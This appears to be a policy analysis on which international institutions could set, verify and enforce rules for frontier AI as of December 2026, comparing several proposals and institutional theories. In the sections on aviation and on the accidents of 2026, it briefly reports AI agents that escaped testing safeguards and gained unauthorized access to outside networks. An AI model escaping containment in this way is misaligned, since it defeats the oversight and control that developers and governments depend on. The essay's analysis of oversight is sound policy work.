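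Other countries have been less inclined to pick a side. Georgia signed the Council of Europe's convention in 2024 and the WAICO agreement in 2026. Kenya helped launch the network of testing institutes and was among the first 29 states to sign in Shanghai. Brazil, Senegal and Serbia belong to the OECD partnership and have signed the WAICO agreement.

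## Predicting where frontier AI rules will be housed

As of December 2026, no international body could write binding rules for frontier AI and apply them in both the United States and China. Governments, UN officials, scientists and company leaders had proposed ways to fill this gap, mostly since September. States may divide the work among several institutions, so it is easier to predict where each task will go than which proposal will win.

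### The proposals

Norway and Finland launched the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models on 21 September. It asks companies to accept mandatory testing before release and to let independent evaluators examine their models. It asks governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. It also asks UN members to build on existing mechanisms and explore a new institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI reaches certain capability thresholds. The Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared this institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). But the Call is not binding and does not create an agency or specify the thresholds, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*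 (2026).

Published counts of the Call's signatories differ. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists 22 names. Two are Finnish and one is the president of the European Commission, so the Call began with 20 countries and the Commission. The Dutch government published the text a day later, and Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026) gives a count of 21 countries and the Commission. Either another country had joined or someone had counted Finland twice. The newsletter Regroup Playbook later put the number above 30 without listing the signatories. As of 22 September, the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed.

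Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the UN General Assembly on 26 September that states should explore a framework convention on AI safeguards. A framework convention is a broad treaty that sets principles, creates institutions and leaves most detailed duties for later. Balakrishnan also suggested a body that would set technical standards as the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) does and verify compliance as the IAEA does. According to CNA's *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards*, he named the UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue as possible foundations. The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* reported that the Turkish president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, made a similar call for a common legal framework.

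At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked states to develop, within a year, a framework for managing AI risks "backed by independent and credible oversight", as Arab News quoted him. He did not say whether it should be a treaty. He leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to carry the plan forward. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) considers the choice of successor critical for this reason.

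Britain wants to broker a global agreement while it chairs the G20 in 2027. It refused to sign the Paris summit's statement in 2025, and a government spokesman said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance, according to Olson's *Paris AI summit's pinky promises aren't enough to keep us safe*.

France has its own text, the Paris Call of 9 November. Six governments (France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain) and ten companies signed it at the start, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, though early reports mentioned only seven companies. Two weeks later, President Emmanuel Macron claimed the support of 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders. In the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), policymakers, researchers and developers promise a common framework for evaluating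 frontier models. The French group CeSIA objects that the text lacks enforcement power, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*. The text would gain some force if companies had to accept its principles to gain access to markets, as Macron has since argued they should, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*.

Britain and France stayed out of the Nordic Call in September and preferred their own forums. The three plans contain much the same demands, so the rivalry seems to be partly about who hosts the talks.

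Company leaders have also asked for international rules. Regroup Playbook reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic backed a "global standards body", while Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wanted Washington to lead on shared standards. OpenAI's leaders have proposed an agency like the IAEA that could inspect systems, require audits and restrict how widely companies deploy a model. These statements show that companies do not reject oversight in principle, but they are weaker evidence of how a company would respond if an inspector asked it to delay a release.

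### The American and Chinese positions

The current US administration has opposed rules that might slow American companies. At the Paris summit in February 2025, Vice President J. D. Vance said that regulation should help the technology develop and that the United States intended to keep its lead, according to Aktuálně.cz's *USA a Británie na summitu v Paříži nepodepsaly deklaraci o umělé inteligenci*. The Independent Singapore's *Singapore Foreign Minister warns it's too late to pause AI development* reported that in September 2026 President Trump dismissed concerns about AI safety as a hoax. That month six companies signed a safety accord with the White House, but it is voluntary and has no formal means of enforcement.

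The United States does cooperate when it keeps control of the terms. On 11 October it stopped blocking American laboratories from giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to their models, according to *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026). Arab48 reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent attended Macron's meeting in November, but that the United States was not among the first signatories. The United States also agreed to a bilateral dialogue with China that either side can end.

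China has been more willing than the United States to sign general declarations. It signed the Bletchley text in 2023 and the Paris text that Vance rejected in 2025. But it did not sign the Call for Control and was not among the first signatories of the Paris Call. Its foreign ministry is instead inviting more countries into the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), the body it founded in Shanghai. Both governments say they want international cooperation, but neither has endorsed an agency that could inspect its own developers.

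### Five tasks and three theories

The search theory of Jupille and colleagues predicts that states will give each task to a body that already does something similar, and look further only if that body proves unsatisfactory. States may instead compare options by the expense of setting up a body, the delay and the temptation to cheat. If control matters most to them, each government will favour the body whose agenda and membership it can shape.

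Producing shared evidence is the easiest task to assign, because the UN panel already exists. It issued a preliminary report in July and its first thematic brief in September. Assessments also do not require governments to make promises they could break, so a body that takes more effort to set up would add little. However, a theory of control predicts trouble, because the United States opposed the appointment of the panel's members and might ignore its findings. The panel also depends on developers for unpublished results. According to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026), Guterres has invited frontier laboratories and safety institutes to engage with the panel, but they can decline.

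For testing standards, states would have to choose among the network of government testing institutes, the ITU and the Organization for Economic Cooperation and Development (OECD). The network is the cheapest choice because its members already employ people who test models. Companies also have a reason to support common tests, because the International Chamber of Commerce warns that differing national standards are raising their costs. But the network does not include China, and *Trusted AI Partnerships* (2026), a brief from the Dutch research institute Clingendael, finds that the United States and China both seek influence through setting standards. One method shared by American partners and another used in China therefore seems more likely than a single method for all countries. Governments that share a test could still regulate differently, as the Japanese prime minister stressed after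 the Paris meeting, according to Libnanews.

Companies have little reason to report incidents honestly, so adding incident reporting to the G7 code and the OECD's reporting system is harder than it looks. When governments planned the testing network in 2024, they also expected it to monitor "AI harms and safety incidents", according to the UK government's announcement.

Suppose each of five developers has one serious accident a year. A developer that reports its accident in full loses 6 units of value through embarrassment and legal risk, and each of the other four learns something worth 2. If all five report, each gains 8 and loses 6, for a net gain of 2. But a developer that stays silent while the others report keeps all 8.

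Legal protection for honest reports might reduce the loss from reporting an accident from 6 to 1, which would weaken but not remove the temptation to stay silent. If investigators discovered half of all unreported accidents, reporting would then be worthwhile with a penalty above 2, rather than above 12 without the protection. A useful registry would therefore need legal protection, penalties and some way to find hidden accidents, such as accepting reports from victims. In October, about 400 scientists from 34 countries argued that voluntary commitments were not enough and asked for an international body to run a registry and set containment standards, which are rules for isolating a model from outside networks while developers test it, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026).

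A theory of control suggests a different difficulty, which is that governments will want to discuss the worst accidents privately because these may involve military networks or reveal weaknesses in a country's defences. The channel between the US and Chinese governments suits such cases better than a public registry.

Agreeing on when to convene states is harder than convening them. A threshold needs a test, a score and someone who can declare that a model has reached it. In Seoul in May 2024, 27 countries and the European Union agreed that a model able to help non-state actors make chemical or biological weapons could pose severe risks. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* lists the United States as a signatory, but not China. More than two years later, the Call for Control still contained no numerical thresholds.

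The meetings could take place in the UN Security Council, which discussed AI in September and November 2026. Nine of its fifteen members can put a matter on the agenda, and no veto applies to that vote. But the United States or China could veto any action the others then proposed. The two countries would probably also want to talk to each other before the full Council met.

### Why verification has no obvious home

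Verification means checking that governments and developers do what they have promised. Every existing candidate for this role lacks either the mandate or access to the places it would need to inspect.

The ITU writes standards but does not carry out inspections. To give it that role, its members would have to expand its mandate, and in Dubai in 2012 the governments that opposed a much smaller change stayed with the old treaty. The OECD decides by consensus, so the United States could block a reform there, and China is not a member. The Council of Europe's convention largely exempts research on unreleased systems. The testing institutes examine models only with permission, and Washington's temporary block showed that a government can withdraw that permission.

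A majority of the UN General Assembly could create an inspectorate but could not force any country to admit its staff. The Security Council could order inspections, but the United States or China could veto the order.

The IAEA has inspectors, and the United States and China are both members. By Wallander's test, its procedures for declaring a site, arranging a visit and protecting secrets are general assets, because they would still make sense with "AI models" in place of "uranium". Its instruments and most of its staff's technical knowledge are specific assets and would be useless for inspecting AI. Two-thirds of its members can amend its statute, but an amendment alone would not give inspectors access to American or Chinese data centres.

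A new agency would also need the cooperation of the United States and China. Each would have to declare where developers train and test frontier models, because inspectors need a list to check for omissions. Inspectors would need to see records and run tests on the models, probably under supervision. The United States would need a law obliging private companies to admit inspectors, and a treaty would also need the consent of two-thirds of the Senate. China would have to let foreigners into facilities it considers strategic. Both countries would have to let the agency report a breach even if the accused government objected, a condition similar to one the Soviet Union rejected in 1946.

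Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, considers such verification practically impossible. He told Lenta.ru that governments would keep their most advanced work secret, that the technology has many users, and that people can build it into all kinds of systems. The last two points are strong objections to tracking every copy of a finished model. They matter less for training, which takes large numbers of specialized chips in a limited number of places. Inspectors could look for those places even if they could not track models after training. The secrecy objection is harder to answer, because an inspection that reveals cheating may also reveal how a model works.

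Invented numbers can again illustrate the trade-off. Suppose the United States and China would each gain 8 from thorough inspections of the other but lose 9 by exposing their own secrets. Both would refuse. If inspections checked only whether a site had exceeded an agreed amount of computing, each country might gain 5 and lose 2 by exposing secrets, for a net gain of 3.

Narrow inspections still have to catch enough cheating to deter it. If a government would gain 10 units of benefit from a secret training run and lose 25 if it were discovered, inspectors would need a better than 40 percent chance of finding it. Research on ways to check computing without revealing models could therefore help an agency more than another declaration of support.

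For frontier AI rules, the search theory predicts that governments will first expand the role of their testing institutes. Comparing costs predicts that states will either found a treaty body or have no real verification, because low-cost institutions do badly where members gain from cheating unnoticed. A theory of control predicts that Washington and Beijing will set up checks on each other that either can stop, and will exclude other countries.

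The record so far supports none of these accounts fully, because nobody verifies any international promise about frontier AI. Some companies have given independent evaluators staff-level access to test their models, which could become a starting point for verification. But the companies grant this access themselves, and there is no common standard for judging the evaluators. Over the next two years, verification will most likely stay voluntary and national. If it becomes international, a limited arrangement between the two powers seems likelier than a universal agency, because only their consent is essential.

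### The predictions, and what would count against them

| Task | If states search outward | If they compare costs | If they seek control | Record to December 2026 | Likeliest home through 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared evidence | UN panel | UN panel, with help from testing institutes | A panel that Washington ignores | A report and a brief; the US opposed the appointments | UN panel |
| Testing standards | Network of testing institutes | The same network | Separate American-led and Chinese-led standards | Network without China | The network for US partners; Chinese bodies for China |
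| Incident reporting | OECD reporting system | A registry with protection and penalties | Private channels for serious cases | Several promises, no common registry | OECD or the network for routine cases; US-China channel for the gravest |
| Verification | A larger role for testing institutes | A treaty agency or nothing | US-China checks that either can end | None | No international home; bilateral checks if any |
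| Convening states | Security Council or G20 | Existing meetings | The US and China talk first | Meetings, but no agreed thresholds | Security Council, after US-China contact |

The theories often name the same body, so the observations that would embarrass each of them are more informative than the predictions alone.

| Task | Against the search theory | Against comparing costs | Against control |
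|---|---|---|---|
| Shared evidence | States found a second global panel while the first does its job | States fund two panels with the same members and the same work | Washington gives the panel confidential evidence without gaining a say in appointments |
| Testing standards | States found a new body while the network's tests satisfy its members | Governments build new laboratories for tests the institutes could do | The US and China both adopt a test that neither led in writing |
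| Incident reporting | States create a registry without first trying to extend the OECD's system | Developers report fully with no protection and no penalties | The US lets a body it cannot block publish accidents at American laboratories |
| Verification | States found an agency before asking any existing body to try | An informal club finds and stops profitable cheating | The US and China accept inspections whose findings neither can block |
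| Convening states | States found a new forum although the Security Council meets when asked | States negotiate a treaty merely to hold meetings | Both powers let someone else declare that a model has crossed a threshold |

An analyst should write down in advance what would count as a body doing its job, because otherwise the search theory's threshold will again fit any outcome. For the UN panel, this could be a yearly report that uses unpublished results from at least some frontier developers. For the network, it could be a completed joint test that several governments rely on when deciding about a model.

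### The Shanghai organization as a test

WAICO is the only new intergovernmental organization for AI that states have founded by treaty, so it is the best available test of whether states create new institutions only as a last resort.

The timing counts against that idea. China proposed WAICO in July 2025, a month before the General Assembly created its panel and Dialogue, and continued with it after they were set up. A government that was searching outward would have waited to see whether they were good enough. China also took part in the ITU, the G20 and the AI summits.

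Supporters of the search theory can reply that China did not belong to every relevant body. The G7, the OECD and the network of testing institutes did much of the detailed work on frontier models without it, so the Chinese government might have seen the existing institutions as closed where it mattered. But a theory of control also predicts that exclusion from a body's agenda and membership would drive a government to found its own, so supporters who make this reply concede most of the argument.

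WAICO's design supports the same conclusion. Its focus on developing countries and lack of political conditions help China gather a large group of states that the Western clubs left out. In a conversation reported by The Business Times, Balakrishnan guessed that China sees AI as a chance it must not miss after falling behind in earlier industrial development, and that it wants fair conditions and access to technology. If he is right, Beijing would have good reason to prefer an organization that spreads AI over one that restrains its leading developers.

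The voting rule would be better evidence about Chinese control than China's speeches are. A Chinese veto would be strong evidence of control, while one vote per state and a freely elected head would be evidence against it.

Other governments may have joined for different reasons. In June 2026 Anthropic switched off two of its models worldwide after an American export-control decision. Answering questions from parliament, the Dutch state secretary Aerdts (2026) confirmed that European users had lost access without any say in the matter. Twenty-nine states signed the WAICO agreement about five weeks later. The timing doesn't show that the shutdown led them to sign, because a country afraid of losing American models can also move closer to the United States. The Netherlands did so that summer when it joined an American-backed alliance on AI and chips (Government of the Netherlands, *The Netherlands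 joins Pax Silica alliance*, 2026). Signing also commits a government to little until it ratifies the agreement.

WAICO therefore looks more like an attempt to shape the agenda and membership than a last resort. This is evidence of its sponsor's motives, but weaker evidence of the motives of the many smaller members who could join without giving up any other forum.

### Atomic energy and aviation as models

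Støre and OpenAI's leaders look to the IAEA because they expect dangers serious enough to justify inspections. Regroup Playbook objects that the agency watches scarce physical materials, while AI is software that people can copy and change. Inspectors could instead monitor chips and data centres, which are physical even if models are not. But the same chip can run weather forecasts or train a dangerous model, so inspectors would learn less from counting chips than they do from weighing uranium.

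A more serious difficulty is that the Non-Proliferation Treaty's compulsory inspections apply only to countries without nuclear weapons. The nuclear powers, including the United States and China, open sites voluntarily. An AI agency that copied this arrangement would exempt those two countries, which have most of the frontier developers, from compulsory inspections. The proposals require something closer to the failed Baruch Plan.

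The IAEA widened its inspections only years after it opened, so an AI agency that starts weak may still be worth creating. Such an agency could offer computing power or guaranteed access to models, much as the IAEA offered help with nuclear technology. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reported that participants at the Barbados summit suggested regional pools of chips for countries that lack them. Such an offer might attract many developing countries, but it would not persuade the United States or China, which already have the chips.

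Regroup Playbook presents the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) as its preferred model for an AI body. The body would handle common standards and leave export controls and access to computing to smaller groups, much as ICAO's founders left routes to bilateral deals. National regulators would enforce the rules, as they do in aviation. Pilots and airlines can report honest mistakes without fear that the reports will be used against them in court, but regulators still punish gross negligence.

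Safety rules would be harder to separate from questions of competition in AI than in aviation, because they would often affect which developer gets ahead. Agreeing on weather reports did not make any airline lose its lead, and the American delegate Fiorello La Guardia joked at the 1944 Chicago conference that "everybody is against bad weather". But isolating an AI model during tests, or waiting for an evaluator, can delay a developer by weeks while its competitors keep working.

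Enforcement also differs between aviation and AI. A government can refuse to let an unsafe aircraft land, and Macron's proposal to make market access depend on the Paris principles would put the same pressure on an AI company that wants customers. But it would not stop an agent from breaking out of a test and reaching a foreign network, which is what happened in the accidents of 2026, because an agent can do this without its developer having access to that market. An escape is also easier to hide than a plane crash, since the developer may be the only one who knows about it.

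Aviation is the better model for standards for AI testing and for incident reports, because developers and governments both want compatible rules in these areas. Atomic energy is the closer comparison for verification, mainly because it shows how much depends on the strongest states.

### Whether the accidents of 2026 were a crisis

Jupille and colleagues expect states to create institutions after breakdowns and major crises. The accidents with AI agents clearly prompted diplomacy. The Call for Control mentions AI systems that escaped testing safeguards and gained unauthorized access to real-world systems, and it appeared about two months after the attack on Hugging Face. The scientists' letter, the Paris Call and the Barbados summit had all followed by the end of November.

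But these were declarations and requests. WAICO's founders did sign a treaty, but China had proposed the organization a year before the attack, so the accidents cannot explain its creation. The accidents also didn't destroy an existing arrangement the way the 1930s and the war destroyed the trading system.

Many influential people also think the present rules are good enough. The European Union's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said in October that the bloc's AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue systems. The AI researcher Yann LeCun treats the incidents mainly as engineering failures. The Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch takes the companies' conduct more seriously, but it warns that a world agreement would take years and wants governments to enforce existing European law and laws against computer attacks, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter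 KI*. On a satisficing view, people who think existing rules are good enough have no reason to look for alternatives.

A crisis matters for prediction when it changes the position of a state that could block or ruin an agreement. The 2026 accidents had little effect of this kind. The United States and China agreed to talk about incidents, and the Trump administration restored British access to models, but neither the United States nor China accepted an outside check on its developers. An accident would be more likely to change their positions if it did obvious damage in both countries and existing law clearly could not have prevented it.

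International agencies can take years to set up, even after a great crisis. The IAEA opened twelve years after the bombing of Hiroshima. Guterres's one-year deadline is realistic for agreeing on a set of principles, but an agency with inspectors is very unlikely to be created in that time.

### One central body or several

Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, drew on the history of other international regimes to compare a central AI organization with a fragmented set of bodies. A central organization can gather political power and avoid duplicated work. But it may be slow to found and hard to change, and it faces a dilemma over membership, because strict rules drive states away and loose ones achieve little. They concluded that a well-designed central body could be beneficial, but that getting stuck with a bad one might be worse than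 fragmentation. They expected fragmentation to persist for the time being and advised watching whether the separate bodies organized themselves.

Events since then have confirmed the expectation. They also allow a check for self-organization, because bodies that coordinate should refer to one another's work. The Paris Call cites the G7's Hiroshima process, the company commitments made in Seoul and the Nordic Call. Singapore wants to build on the UN panel and Dialogue. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that Guterres, speaking to the Security Council on 24 November, asked states to use those two bodies to agree on common evaluation methods. These are signs of the deference that Pratt found in other fields. None yet connects the Western clubs with WAICO, and a conflict between their rules would be the hardest to repair.

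The UN has the best claim to be a central home for frontier AI rules because every state belongs to it. Regroup Playbook argues that this advantage will not last indefinitely while rival AI blocs compete for control. Small states have the most to gain from a central forum, since they can seldom keep up with a dozen separate ones. Balakrishnan argued that an arrangement would not last unless all states had a meaningful stake in it.

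How many states need to join depends on the task. Suppose the United States and China each produce 40 of every 100 units of risk, and all other countries together produce 20. A loose universal agreement that cuts risk by a tenth would remove 10 units. A stricter agreement among all countries except China that halves its members' risk would remove 30. An agreement between only the United States and China that halves their risk would remove 40. On these invented figures, the agreement with the fewest members reduces risk the most, although the other countries would have no say in it and would have to trust what the two powers told them.

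Shared evidence, by contrast, benefits from wider membership, because each additional country can add observations and has more reason to believe findings that its own experts helped to write. A single organization for all five tasks would have to meet both requirements, so separate institutions are a better bet for now, with verification kept small enough for the United States and China to accept and evidence open to everyone.

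The main danger of dividing the rules among separate institutions is that each will define terms differently. If one registry counts an agent's unauthorized access to a network as a serious incident and another counts only the damage it does, a developer can report to the more lenient one. A common definition of an incident and a common way of describing test results would remove much of this danger, and states could agree on both without creating a new institution. The UN panel could draft them, since they depend more on evidence than on policy. Whether American and Chinese developers then used the same definitions would be an early sign of how much further common rules could go.
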